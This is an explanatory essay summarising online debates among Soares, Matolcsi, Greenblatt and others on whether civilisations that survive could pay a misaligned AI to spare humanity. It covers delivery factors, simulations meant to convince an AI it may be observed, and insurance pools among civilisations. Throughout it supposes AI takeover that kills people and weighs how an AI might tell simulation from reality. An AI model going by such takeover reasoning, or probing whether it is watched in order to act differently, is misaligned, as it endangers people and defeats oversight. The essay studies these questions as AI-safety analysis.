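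Branches that split off earlier might include far more capable civilisations. Soares considers a case where one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan, a better-coordinated Earth from Yudkowsky's fiction, and nearly all of those branches survive. Each could flip 30 coins to pick one of a billion lost civilisations and spend a millionth of its resources on it. By the break-even arithmetic, this averages 10^-15 of a universe for each lost branch. Soares gives a figure a thousand times lower, but either would amount to thousands of stars, plenty to keep a small civilisation running. Even the higher figure is about 15,000 times too small to make up for a month's delay.

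Soares doubts that, if this civilisation fails at alignment, humanity survives in anything like 1% of branches, even counting every branch since about 12,000 years ago. The surviving branches would probably need to have split from ours at least a generation ago and then been lucky in who was born. Beyond those branches, other species are the most likely to pay the AI.

The starting point also affects how much a promise made today is worth. Matolcsi argues that people here help to save themselves by deciding to pay, because their decision is evidence that people in luckier branches will decide the same. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building, thinks, "I would do that too, if I were big and strong," and deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepts the comparison for rescuers like dath ilan, who split off long ago, but not for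 genetic copies of people alive now, because the copies' decisions should be fairly strongly correlated with the originals'. If the winning share is large enough only when counted from several generations back, the payers will be strangers, and promises made here will be weak evidence of what they do.

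## Paying an AI whose goals the payers must guess

A payment in paperclips is worthless to an AI that wants gold obelisks. Nearly every example so far has set d, the delivery factor, to 1, which assumes the winners know exactly what to buy. But the winners live in branches where no misaligned AI took over, and Soares pointed out in 2022 that they would struggle to work out what had killed everyone elsewhere. If 1% of branches survive, the other 99% will be split among many goals, with perhaps 1% making paperclips, another 1% making giant gold obelisks, and so on. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* answers this objection in a footnote, which set off a long argument in the comments about how large d could be.

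### A hundred bits of possible goals

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. In the 2024 thread, a commenter called quetzal_rainbow supposed that it takes 100 bits to describe the goals of a misaligned AI built on Earth. That allows for

2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30

types of AI. (The comment says 10^33, which is about 800 times too many.)

No civilisation could give ten planets to every type of AI, because that would take 1.3 × 10^31 planets. Even on Ord's highest estimate of the number of stars, the winners would have only about 1.7 × 10^28 if they turned every star within reach into Earth-sized planets. Divided equally, that would give each type about a seventy-fifth of a planet in return for sparing a whole one. quetzal_rainbow concluded that any misaligned AI would ignore such an offer and take the planet it was asked to spare.

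This reasoning accounts for the low probability that the winners pick any particular type, but not the equally low probability that this type takes over. If all 10^30 types are equally likely, the obelisk-maker wins in only one losing branch in 10^30. Averaged over all branches, it gives up almost nothing by sparing people, so a tiny average payment is enough to compensate it.

### Drawing one goal at random

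Matolcsi replied that each civilisation can "spin a big quantum wheel" and pay whichever type of AI comes up, instead of paying every type. The wheel stops in different places in different branches, so every type gets paid somewhere.

To see why this works, suppose a certain type takes over in a fraction p of the losing branches, and the winners draw it equally often, so that a fraction p of the winning branches pay for its goals. That type at least breaks even if

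w × p × f ≥ m × p × c.

Dividing both sides by p leaves

w × f ≥ m × c,

which is the break-even condition with d equal to 1. A rare type gets paid rarely, but it also gives something up rarely, and the two effects cancel.

For example, suppose there are only three types. Let w = 0.1, m = 0.9 and c = 1 in 100 million, and suppose the winners pay 10 parts in 100 million, slightly more than the break-even payment of 9. The gains and losses below are in billionths of a universe, averaged over all branches.

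| What the AI wants | Share of losing branches, and of draws | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 50% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Gold obelisks | 30% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Corkscrews | 20% | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Each type gains 11% more than it gives up, exactly as it would if it were the only type there was.

The draws have to roughly match how often each type really arises. If the winners always bought paperclips, the other two types would get nothing and would have no reason to spare anyone, so people would die in half of the losing branches. If the winners drew each type a third of the time, each would gain 3.3 billionths. That is more than enough for the obelisk and corkscrew AIs, but the paperclip AIs give up 4.5 billionths, so they would refuse. The winners would have to raise the whole payment by 35% for them to accept. Each type in effect has its own delivery factor, which is how often the winners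 draw it divided by how often it arises. For the paperclip AIs in this example, the factor is two thirds.

Another commenter, avturchin, compared the idea to resurrecting a particular dead person by generating a random file. One experimenter has practically no chance of succeeding. But if copies of the experimenter do the same in an enormous number of other branches, each produces somebody, and everyone who could be brought back is brought back somewhere. In the same way, a payer's wrong guess about one AI's goals is correct for another AI.

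Greenblatt thought the argument, like the bargain itself, would also work across merely possible worlds. Matolcsi was less confident and admitted in the footnote to being "a little worried that I get this argument wrong."

The winners also need a way to draw AI types at the right rates. Matolcsi thinks they could simulate the creation of many AIs and see what those AIs want. They wouldn't have to list every possible goal or calculate how common each one is. Matolcsi sees about a 50% chance that they would need to run simulations of some kind to find out. The simulated histories would then have to produce the same mix of AIs as the real ones.

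### Civilisations that never existed

Soares doubted that the winners could manage this. They would be trying to reconstruct civilisations that lost, and Soares expected most of their reconstructions to be of civilisations that looked plausible but had almost no weight in any real branch, so paying those civilisations' AIs would be a waste.

Suppose that T types of AI really arise, all equally often, and that the winners can narrow the possibilities down only to 2^N × T types, with the real ones somewhere among them. If they draw from this longer list at random, they pick each real type only 2^-N times as often as it arises, so

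d = 2^-N.

With ten bits of leftover uncertainty, only about one payment in a thousand goes to an AI that exists anywhere.

Soares explained where the leftover bits come from by comparing history to gas in a box. Someone compresses a mole of gas into one corner, releases it and lets it bounce around for 13 billion years. Someone else then measures the pressure and temperature and tries to work out where the molecules are. It's easy to write down an arrangement that fits the measurements. But if every molecule in the real arrangement reversed course, the gas would eventually gather in the corner again, and almost none of the other arrangements that fit would do that.

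If the "corner" was half of the box, the original gas had one bit less uncertainty per molecule than the gas that now seems to fill the whole box, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 leftover bits for a mole of gas. Guessing how the gas looked ten minutes ago and simulating it from there hardly helps, because that guess is nearly as uncertain. Soares thought one would basically have to start from the beginning, which for civilisations means the big bang. He also compared the real branches to thin, wiggly curves etched all over a disk. It is much harder to pick a point on one of the curves than to pick any point on the disk.

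Soares guessed that a distant branch of humanity could spend whole stars on working out the AI's goals and still have more than 50 bits of uncertainty left. He considered even 50 "very very generous" and thought the number could easily be 1,000.

Fifty bits would ruin almost any deal. Suppose that winning and losing branches are equally common and that sparing people delays the AI by a month, with no rivals, so that c is about 1.5 × 10^-11. The winners offer a thousand times that much. Since 2^50 is about 1.1 × 10^15, the AI's average gain falls from 1,000 times what it gives up to

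1,000 / (1.1 × 10^15) ≈ 9 × 10^-13

times what it gives up, or less than a trillionth. To break even, each winning branch would have to pay about 17,000 universes. The original margin could have absorbed only about ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. With 1,000 bits left over, d would be about 10^-301.

Leftover bits have the same effect as the coin flips that make winning branches rare. If victory takes b flips and there are N leftover bits, then w × d is 2^-(b + N), so any limit on flips applies to the total of flips and leftover bits. For a month's delay without rivals, that limit is 36 even if the winners pay everything they have, so 50 leftover bits alone exceed it. The limit for buying a single star is 75. Soares also considered a case where one in a billion of humanity's cousin branches survives, which is like needing 30 flips. Adding the 50 bits brings the total to 80, which is over the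 limit and agrees with Soares's conclusion that those survivors couldn't buy a star.

The gas comparison probably exaggerates how much the winners need to know. Two paperclip maximisers with entirely different histories can use the same paperclips, so the winners have to guess the AI's goals but not the rest of its world. If 100 bits are enough to describe those goals, choosing at random from all 2^100 possibilities leaves the winners at most 100 bits off. An excess of 1,000 bits is possible only if the goals take at least that many bits to describe, which they might if training gives AIs very messy goals. Winners who want to save a particular civilisation have a harder task because they must identify its people as well as its AI.

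### Two AIs that can't tell which is real

Matolcsi couldn't see how the objection applied to the simulation offer, where the winners can ask the simulated AI what it wants and pay it accordingly. In his example, only two AIs exist. A paperclip maximiser lives in a simulation run by aliens in another galaxy, and a corkscrew maximiser lives in the real world. God tells both that one of them is simulated, but not which. The simulated AI gets ten real planets if it gives up a planet, while the real AI gets nothing for giving one up.

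Assuming even odds, each AI expects to gain

(1/2 × 10) − (1/2 × 1) = 4.5 planets

on average by giving one up, so Matolcsi expects both to do it. The corkscrew maximiser gives up its planet even though the aliens have never heard of it and will never make it a corkscrew. All that the aliens need is a simulation that an AI can't distinguish from reality.

Soares replied that God's announcement was misleading because it gave the two possibilities comparable weight. A real AI would get no such announcement and would have to look around and assign some probability, p, to being in a real branch. The simulators could have chosen any of 2^N worlds, so the probability that they chose this one is only about p × 2^-N. Unless they ran exponentially many simulations, the AI should be practically certain that its world was real.

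According to Matolcsi, this assumes the AI knows things it doesn't. The AI can't work out from the big bang that its planet's gravity should be 9.8 metres per second squared, or that its creator should be called Sam Altman. Such details are just as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one, so the probability of being real should shrink by the same factor of 2^-N, leaving the odds unchanged.

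A commenter called dxu sided with Soares, arguing that a full description of a simulated world must describe the real branch that contains it and also locate the simulation within that branch. On this view, a real world needs only the description of the branch, so an ideal reasoner that favours simple explanations should favour the real one. Matolcsi answered that one also has to locate Earth in its branch, which should take about as long a description as locating a server on some other planet.

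### The $100 bet

By this point Matolcsi was frustrated enough to offer to pay Soares $100 if judges they both trusted decided against him. Soares accepted, provided there were three judges. They moved to a private document to agree on the terms, and Soares changed his mind before they needed a judge.

Soares then posted what he had conceded in the thread. He now accepted that the simulators' draws don't have to be meaningfully more spread out than reality. For instance, they could watch planets in their territory where life had evolved, wait until the inhabitants were about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample. The sample would then come from real physical processes, so N would be close to zero. There might be no such aliens, and hiding from them might take a lot of resources, but Soares agreed that worlds where this worked were enough for Matolcsi's argument to hold.

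Soares also conceded that misaligned AIs should accept the offer even if the draws were very spread out, and called his earlier argument on this point "straightforwardly incorrect". This holds as long as the simulations are convincing and the AIs can't predict any difference between the goals that arise in reality and in simulations. If they all accept, misaligned AIs as a group end up controlling more of reality, so each of them can expect to gain. This happens in the two-AI example, where the aliens pay for paperclips and a corkscrew maximiser spares people.

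For an AI in this position, d is effectively 1, and the 50 or 1,000 leftover bits no longer matter.

Soares still thought the simulations added nothing, because the watchers could get the same result with less effort. They could introduce themselves to the AI, buy its makers for one star, and give the makers another, rather than hide and give the AI two stars for leaving its makers one. So he continued to see the scheme as a sale of people to nearby aliens, and expected whatever future those people got to be weird rather than nice. But he granted that the share of aliens acting on an agreement, rather than on a whim, was "not vanishingly small". Matolcsi would still run some ordinary simulations, which might protect people in worlds where the AI eventually finds no friendly aliens within reach.

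dxu thought that Soares had been wrong to concede. If the simulators' guesses are much more spread out than reality, most of the worlds they simulate match no real branch at all. An ideal reasoner would know this and would expect a simulated world to look wrong somewhere. If it found itself in a world that matched a real branch exactly, and no simulator had happened to copy that branch, it would correctly conclude that it wasn't in a simulation. dxu admitted that this depended on telling a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do, and was open to correction.

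Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool in this way, and that simulators who couldn't fool it would lose most of their purchasing power. He thought this didn't matter because the simulators could still watch real aliens.

How much dxu's objection matters depends on when the AI decides. Matolcsi's offer requires the AI to commit while it is young, when it cannot compare its world with every real branch. A mature superintelligence might be able to tell that nobody was paying for its particular goals. In a trade without simulations, the winners would still have to draw goals at roughly the right rates. After Soares withdrew his argument, nobody in the thread estimated how well they could do that.

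### Goals the payers won't serve

Even winners who know exactly what an AI wants may refuse to provide it. Matolcsi finds it plausible that an AI trained on human data will have strong preferences about what happens to humans or other sentient beings. Some of these preferences would be odd but tolerable. For example, if the AI wanted to fill space with rats on heroin, the winners could treat it like a paperclip maximiser. Other preferences would make it a moral atrocity to give the AI ten planets.

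The winners might be able to offer a substitute. Matolcsi imagines an AI that loves fox-hunting. The winners could give it 30 planets instead of ten if it hunted only robot foxes that couldn't feel anything, which it would find less authentic but still enjoy. If it valued each of these planets a third as much as one with real foxes, d would be 1/3. With w = 0.1, m = 0.9 and c = 1 in 100 million, the break-even payment would rise from 9 parts in 100 million to 27. Faville also warned that restricting how AIs could use the resources they received might make those resources much less valuable to them.

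For some AIs there may be no acceptable substitute. Then d is zero and the AI has no reason to spare anyone, but the winners could still make a deal with the others. Suppose the third type in the earlier example wanted something monstrous instead of corkscrews. The winners could leave it out and draw the paperclip AIs 62.5% of the time and the obelisk AIs 37.5% of the time. The break-even payment would fall from 9 parts in 100 million to 7.2 because there would be fewer AIs to pay, but people would go unprotected in a fifth of the losing branches.

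The winners might also want to pay such an AI for more than sparing Earth. Matolcsi suggests that even a total utilitarian, who would reject the ordinary trade, might pay it a lot to guarantee that it wouldn't do the worst things it had in mind with the rest of its universe.

An AI might also care about this particular Earth, for example by wanting something done to the people on it. The winners can't supply that in another branch. In a simulation, granting the AI's wish might take away the simulated people's freedom. If those people were actors or unconscious imitations, the AI might lose interest once it found out.

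This kind of AI also gives up far more by leaving Earth alone. If Earth accounted for half of everything it valued, c would be 0.5. With w = 0.1 and m = 0.9, each winning branch would then have to pay 4.5 universes, even if all of the payment was useful to the AI. Matolcsi agrees that such an AI would be a serious problem and expects AIs that allow no compromise to be relatively rare, but does not estimate how rare.

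## A mutual insurance pool among civilisations

If the branches where humans succeed are as rare as Soares thinks, people in the losing branches need somebody else to pay for them. In the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt suggested other evolved species. Any species about to build powerful AI risks losing control of it, so the species has good reason to want insurance before it knows the outcome. Many such species could each resolve to pay for the others if they succeed. A species that fails could then be rescued by any that succeeded, as well as by luckier versions of itself.

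In the break-even condition, w grows to include everything controlled by any evolved species willing to pay, not just the branches that humans control. But m grows as well, because the civilisations that succeed now have many more failed ones to protect. A large pool therefore helps only if a large enough share of its members succeed.

After reading the comments, Matolcsi said that if he were writing the post again, he would put more weight on the idea of an "acausal insurance contract" between young civilisations that don't yet know their chances. He also wanted the contract to insure against being born in a small universe, with winners in big ones covering everyone else. Greenblatt doubted that this part would work exactly as described, because saving people in places with more measure would take more resources.

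A civilisation belongs to the pool, without a formal agreement, if it would have given up resources to help others had it aligned its AI. The civilisations that succeeded have to work out whether each one that died would have done so, and those that would have kept everything get no help. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes a harsher arrangement, in which civilisations commit in advance to act against misaligned AIs and punish other civilisations that don't commit. They would also have to send each other messages, so the scheme isn't entirely acausal. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* also relies on a broadcast. The hope is that an AI will keep its makers alive if it expects other civilisations to treat it better for doing so.

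### Three planets

Greenblatt's simplest example has three planets with evolved life, all in the same universe and with equal measure. Each has a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, independently of the others. The inhabitants know all this, and they would give up as much as 1/1,000 of their future resources to avoid dying.

Without a pool, the people of any one planet die with probability 1/2. With a pool, one winner is enough to save everybody, so they die only if all three planets fail:

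1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Greenblatt doesn't work out the bill, but it is small. If sparing people takes 1 part in 100 million of an AI's resources, the winners break even with the AIs by paying these amounts:

| Planets that succeed | Chance | What each winner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1/8 | nothing |
| Two | 3/8 | half a part in 100 million |
| One | 3/8 | 2 parts in 100 million |
| None | 1/8 | nobody is left to pay |

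A lone winner therefore gives 1/50,000 of the amount it was willing to give. If it offered the full 1/1,000, each of the two AIs would get 1/2,000. That would compensate an AI for any likely delay, but not for losing a thousandth of its chance of taking over. During the takeover itself, the pool has the same weakness as the original bargain.

The table assumes that an AI can find out whether any planet succeeded before it decides what to do with the people on its own planet. If it had to decide without knowing, it would expect payment only three quarters of the time, so it would want a third more. In return, it would also spare people in the last case, where all three planets had failed, provided it stuck to its decision after learning that nobody could pay.

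More members make the pool safer. With ten independent planets, everyone dies only about one time in a thousand.

### One per cent of reality, one part in a million

For the real multiverse, Greenblatt offered a deliberately conservative estimate. Suppose evolved life ends up with 1% of all resources, weighted by measure, and spends a millionth of its share on saving other civilisations from being killed. The average payment is

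0.01 × 0.000001 = 0.00000001,

or 1 part in 100 million, which Greenblatt said "gets you a lot."

The payment covers a delay of almost exactly one year, since Matolcsi's upper limit on the AI's loss from a year's delay is also 1 part in 100 million. If misaligned AIs hold the other 99%, they give up 0.99 parts on average and receive 1, a margin of about 1%. The deal would fail if even 2% of the payment were lost in delivery, or if the AI's loss were worked out using the shell calculation for rivals on every side, which triples it.

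The margin is much wider if the AI has no close rivals. It also depends heavily on how much evolved life controls, and Greenblatt's own best guess was 50%, though the same comment considers a figure as low as 1 in 1,000. With the payment fixed at a millionth, the AIs receive these multiples of what they give up:

| Share held by evolved life | A year's delay, at Matolcsi's ceiling | A year's delay, no rivals | A month's delay, no rivals |
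|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 times | 5,500 times | 66,000 times |
| 1% | 1.01 times | 55 times | 670 times |
| 0.1% | a tenth | 5.5 times | 66 times |

Soares was willing to assume that mostly non-human life gets 1%, but less willing to assume that it would spend a millionth of that on saving aliens in general, because he expected species to favour creatures more like themselves. Greenblatt said the payment could come from either self-interest or kindness. Only a self-interested payment is insurance, since a kind civilisation would pay to save even people who would never have done the same in return.

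An offer too small to spare humanity in every branch might still save people in some. Soares imagined an AI that hears humanity is insured, tosses quantum coins and lets people live in only a small fraction of branches. An AI with linear value has no reason to refuse such a deal. If it receives a tenth of what sparing everyone would take, as in the bottom left of the table, it can spare people in a tenth of the branches and break even. Soares thought the fraction could be so small that it would mean about as much to people as the thought that they might wake up in somebody's simulation after a fatal car crash.

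### When everyone fails together

Insurance works best when members' losses are unrelated. A fire insurer can pay for one burnt house out of the premiums on a thousand others, but not if the whole city burns down. Soares thought alignment failures would be more like the citywide fire.

To see how much this matters, return to the three planets, but suppose that alignment is either easy for everyone or hard for everyone, with even odds. If it's easy, each planet succeeds 95% of the time. If it's hard, each succeeds only 5% of the time. Any one planet still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three fail is now

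1/2 × 0.05³ + 1/2 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.43.

The pool lowers each planet's risk of death from 50% to 43%, but would have lowered it to 12.5% if the failures had been independent.

A much bigger pool largely fixes this. With a hundred planets, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 0.3%, even if alignment is hard. The planets that succeed have to give up more, though, because if only one in 20 succeeds, each has 19 others to rescue.

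More generally, if a fraction s of the members succeed, each winner has (1 − s)/s losers to cover, and its bill is

c × (1 − s) / s.

Greenblatt took Soares's views to mean roughly an 85% chance of takeover, but thought someone with those views should still expect more than 0.1% of similar-looking civilisations to keep control, even in the worst tenth of the worlds where Earth fails. At exactly 0.1%, each civilisation that keeps control has to compensate the AIs of 999 that don't. If each AI gives up 1 part in 100 million of its resources, compensating them all takes about 1 part in 100,000 of the survivor's resources, a hundredth of the 1/1,000 that the aliens in the example would give.

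The pool reaches that ceiling when each winner has 100,000 losers to cover, so it fails if fewer than about 1 civilisation in 100,000 succeeds. With a smaller budget or a costlier rescue, it fails much sooner:

| What each AI gives up | Lowest survival rate if winners pay 1 in 1,000 | Lowest survival rate if winners pay 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| A month's delay, no rivals | 1 in 66 million | 1 in 66,000 |
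| A year's delay, no rivals | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 5,500 |
| A year's delay, at Matolcsi's ceiling | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| A thousandth of its chance of taking over | 1 in 2 | more than 99.9% |

So the pool can still work under strong correlation, provided the survival rate stays above these limits. Greenblatt's estimate was far more optimistic than the 0.1% example. With a 35% chance of takeover in our universe, Greenblatt guessed that 30% of comparable universes would avoid it even in the worst tenth of worlds. Each winner would then have to cover only two or three losers.

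Soares thought there was a decent chance that failure was "hypercorrelated". In many of the worlds where he expected people to die, a civilisation like dath ilan could have solved the problem, but this Earth was nowhere near solving it. If humanity joined a pool with aliens who looked about as doomed as itself, it would be hardly better off than if it had joined one with every human branch of the past 12,000 years.

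Neither of them derived a survival rate. The 0.1% is an intuition about what a pessimist ought to believe, and a pessimist who puts some weight on alignment being nearly impossible for anything like humanity could reasonably go lower. If the ceiling is 1/1,000, the estimate would have to be at least another hundred times lower for the pool to fail, but if the ceiling is one in a million, the pool already fails at 0.1%.

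### Choosing strategies at random

If civilisations fail together because they all make the same mistake, they could try to make different ones. Similarly, Turchin and Yampolskiy's *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that nobody has seen any aliens because every civilisation may die in some late disaster that it fails to foresee, even while trying to avoid it. The title refers to a puzzle in which a man flees from Damascus to Aleppo to escape Death, but Death has predicted the move. If any carefully reasoned plan leads to the disaster, a civilisation might avoid it by choosing a plan at random.

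In May 2025 a LessWrong user applied this to the rescue of other civilisations. The user proposed drawing a random number by a method fixed in advance. If the number was above the 95th percentile, everyone worried about AI would adopt MIRI's very pessimistic strategy, with less arguing and more urgency. For example, people at an AI lab would quit if MIRI told them the lab was doing more harm than good. Readers who found a 5% chance too high could use 1%.

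Suppose that every civilisation that carries on as normal fails, while 2% of those that adopt the drastic strategy survive. If 5% adopt it, then 5% × 2% = 0.1% of all civilisations survive. At that rate, which is the one in Greenblatt's example, the survivors could rescue the other 99.9% using about 1 part in 100,000 of each survivor's resources. If every civilisation had carried on as normal instead of randomising, there would have been no survivors to rescue the others.

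The drawback is that some civilisations will follow a strategy they expect to be worse. A total utilitarian might object because this could reduce the expected number of happy lives, and the proposal's author accepted that. The proposal also assumes that a civilisation can have a strategy. One commenter doubted this, seeing civilisations as the combined behaviour of many individuals. A random number has little effect if most of the people building AI ignore it. History also supplies a lot of randomness already, and adding more helps only if the civilisations would otherwise have been too similar.

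### The smoker with a tumour

Soares's second objection was that the civilisations most able to pay would refuse to join. In the analogy, they are like people asked to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. The smoker is a civilisation as incompetent as ours, and the tumour is the AI it is about to build. People might donate to the smoker's medical bills, but that would be charity, not insurance.

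The smoker might argue that the others would all have wanted a pool before they looked for tumours, when they didn't know which of them were ill. Soares has them answer that they don't smoke. Insurers call the general problem adverse selection. The people at highest risk are the keenest to buy insurance, those at lowest risk drop out, and those who are left can't afford to cover each other.

Suppose half the members are competent and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half never succeed. If the competent ones formed their own pool, each winner would give about 0.11 parts in 100 million of its resources. In the mixed pool, each would give 1.2 parts, which is 11 times as much but still negligible for anyone prepared to give 1/1,000. A refusal by competent civilisations to join the mixed pool would matter more if the hopeless ones vastly outnumbered them. With a million hopeless civilisations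 for each competent one, every winner would have to give about 1.1% of its resources to save all the losers, and one that gave only 1/1,000 could save only about a tenth of its share. Soares seems to expect something closer to this, since he guesses that nearly everyone who would settle for such a deal is about as doomed as humanity.

Greenblatt replied that the smoker should have joined at age ten, before taking up smoking. In Greenblatt's version, everyone in a selfish society has a one-in-ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. Any child who promises a millionth of their galaxy, if they get one, receives excellent health insurance in case they don't. Many would accept, and the insurer would profit greatly. People do something similar when they buy life insurance young. Greenblatt thought irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection stop them from insuring their whole future income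 this way.

Greenblatt also did not think humanity had to trick anyone. The pool could consist entirely of civilisations that looked about as competent as ours. If Soares gave humanity a 15% chance of keeping control, humanity had the same chance of being one of the contributors, so it had something real to offer the others.

That answers the charge of fraud, but it makes the members' failures more correlated. The civilisations with the best reason to join are those that can't tell their prospects apart, and they are also the most likely to fail for the same reason as one another. Failures would be less correlated in a more varied pool, but some of its members would have good reason to think they were safer than the rest.

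### Paying after the coin has landed

Greenblatt's argument depends on civilisations continuing to pay after they learn that they were never in much danger. In one example, each civilisation currently puts its risk of takeover at 50%, but by thinking for a while it could find out that the true figure is either 99.99999% or one in a billion. All of them would like to agree to the pool before finding out, but those that turn out to be safe would get nothing from it afterwards.

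Decision theorists have a puzzle with the same structure, called the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you are the sort of person who would have handed over $100 on tails. It lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying now gets you nothing. But a policy of paying is worth an average of

(1/2 × $10,000) − (1/2 × $100) = $4,950

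before the toss, so an agent that follows updateless decision theory pays. In the version Greenblatt had in mind, the coin is a fact of mathematics, such as whether the 20th digit of pi is odd. Anyone can look that up, just as a competent civilisation can work out that it was always going to succeed.

Soares agreed that good reasoners sometimes pay in such cases. He expected competent civilisations to look for places where their history could have gone wrong and pay to save the people who would otherwise die there. They would do this even if they had never promised to, because they would prefer to be slightly poorer in a multiverse where everyone lived.

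Soares rejected ignoring one's own competence. He argued that the predictor is offering money for a decision that doesn't depend on a certain fact, so the offer is worth taking only if the money exceeds the fact's value to the decision. Ignoring a late digit of pi loses nothing, but a civilisation's competence is closely tied to its ability to reason at all. He therefore compared the pool to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. Competent civilisations would be suspicious of it and would expect to find better insurance by thinking harder.

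Faville thought this misidentified the buyer, which would be the aligned AI that humanity might one day build. That AI could rescue aliens and predict what they will do, which humans today can't. Its reasoning ability needn't have much to do with how well its makers handled alignment. It could consider everything about another civilisation's history up to roughly our own stage, while setting aside the mathematical facts that determine whether such a history leads to an aligned AI. Faville compared this to not looking up a digit of pi.

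Faville's reply persuades me that an advanced trader could leave out the awkward fact without reasoning badly in general, but it doesn't show that the trader would want to. Faville also listed ways the deal could fail, such as that few AIs from Earth might follow updateless decision theory.

### Better uses for the premium

Even a civilisation that wanted insurance might not spend its budget on humanity. Soares gave the example of a civilisation with a few rogues who might launch an AI prematurely. It could study them, work out fairly precisely what their AI would want, and make that AI an offer. This would protect its own people against a known danger, and Soares expected enough such opportunities to use up the whole budget before any of it went to humanity.

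He also asked why the winners would pay a misaligned AI when they could recreate the dead civilisation themselves. Identifying who died might be no harder than identifying what the AI that killed them wants, and the winners would save on transaction costs. This is a good objection if the aim is for the same minds to exist somewhere, but recreating them elsewhere doesn't help people who want their friends and children to go on living on the Earth they already have, which is what Greenblatt's aliens were paying for.

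Faville expected less competition between the pool and other spending than Soares did. Humanity's AI would offer a large amount of resources for something that takes very little to provide, so a partner would end up with more resources, which it could use in its other deals. This reasoning holds for partners who want resources, but less well for those who mainly want insurance.

Late in the exchange, Soares tried to summarise what Greenblatt was proposing. Humanity spends a millionth of its resources on the pool if it lives. If only one member in a thousand succeeds, and distance, fees and a sweetener for the AI use up another factor of a thousand, then each dead civilisation still gets

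1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a trillion

of a universe spent on it. That is about what Redwood Research thinks an AI would give up to keep people only as software. At Ord's rate it could pay for a full month's delay in only one losing branch out of 15.

Soares had two further worries about a payment of that size. Other parties might outbid it, and even well-meaning aliens might not know what to buy. They might, for instance, give each human freedom and a budget of wishes in a way that many humans wouldn't survive.

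### The participants' odds

Greenblatt ended the discussion by agreeing with Soares that kindness was more likely than insurance to save people. Greenblatt's "wild guess" was that insurance schemes had a 35% chance of mattering if kindness didn't already provide most of what payment could achieve, or 20% on Soares's more pessimistic view of AI risk.

Faville gave about a 30% chance that humanity would survive a misaligned AI to a substantial extent through some kind of insurance trade, assuming nothing that took fewer resources had already saved it. Faville gave another 15% to something like "evidential cooperation in large worlds", in which agents cooperate because their decisions are evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do, and 10% to schemes that look similar but differ in more important ways.

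Soares didn't give a probability. He thought it more useful to ask whether insurance would make up a large part of what people should expect to experience after a takeover, and he doubted it would. Premiums seemed high to him and failures seemed correlated, so he expected the pool to contribute very little compared with nearby aliens buying copies of people's minds for their own reasons.

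## Eighty payers: what the winners would give and where the price settles

In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi turned the payment from a fraction of a universe into a number of people. Suppose humanity solves alignment in the next few years and shares the universe equally among the 8 billion people now alive. One part in 100 million, Matolcsi's ceiling on what a year's delay costs the AI, is then the share of

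8,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 80 people.

Matolcsi doesn't expect exactly this division but thinks it might be a decent model.

Eighty people are enough only if winning and losing branches are equally common and the AI accepts a payment that just covers its loss. Matolcsi conceded that the real number would be somewhat higher for both reasons. With w = 0.1 and m = 0.9, each winning branch has nine losing ones to pay for, which takes 720 people. If the payers also give the AI twice its minimum, so that it has a clear reason to accept, they need

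80 × 9 × 2 = 1,440 people.

These people would have to give away everything they own, but a larger group could give much less. If 144 million people joined in, or just under 2% of the population, each would give 1 part in 100,000 of their share. The number of whole shares depends heavily on what the AI gives up:

| What the AI gives up | Whole shares needed if w = 0.1 | Whole shares needed if w = 0.01 |
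|---|---|---|
| A month's delay, no rivals | 2 | 24 |
| A year's delay, no rivals | 26 | about 290 |
| A year's delay, at Matolcsi's ceiling | 1,440 | about 16,000 |
| A thousandth of its chance of taking over | 144 million | about 1.6 billion |

Matolcsi expects people to set aside 1 part in 10 million, which is 800 shares. At the ceiling, with w = 0.1, the AI needs 720 shares to break even, so 800 leaves it a margin of 11%.

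The calculation also depends on many people owning the universe. Suppose each owner independently has a 1% chance of being willing to pay. With a thousand owners, the chance that none is willing is about 1 in 23,000, and a single willing owner could cover the 1,440 shares with about 0.02% of their own. With ten owners, there is a 90% chance that none is willing.

### Why the winners might not pay

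A total utilitarian's objection to the trade looks stronger when the payment is counted in stars. The three galaxies lost to a year's delay hold about 300 billion stars. If the winners give twice that, they give up 600 billion stars for each Earth they save, or 75 for every person on it.

Soares's guess that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones makes the trade look even worse to such a person. It matters much less to someone who has a separate reason to save Earth. Suppose the value of a universe grows with the square of its size. Giving up 18 parts in 100 million of it, as the 1,440 people do, then lowers its value by 36 parts in 100 million. That is twice the loss they would take if value grew in proportion to size, but it is still tiny.

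The winners might also stop caring. Matolcsi himself imagined a future self who has been safe for a million years and finds the trade "obviously not worth it from our enlightened total utilitarian perspective." Sceptics in the thread doubted that his promise would bind that future self. One commenter explained why a hundred-millionth, which is a tenth of a cent to someone with $100,000, might seem like more to the winners than it does to people today. At present, an extra dollar matters less the more money someone has, partly because people spend money on opportunities that run out. Future utilitarians would spend directly on what they ultimately value, such as happy lives, and might never run out of uses for another galaxy. The commenter also doubted that they would feel they owed their former selves anything.

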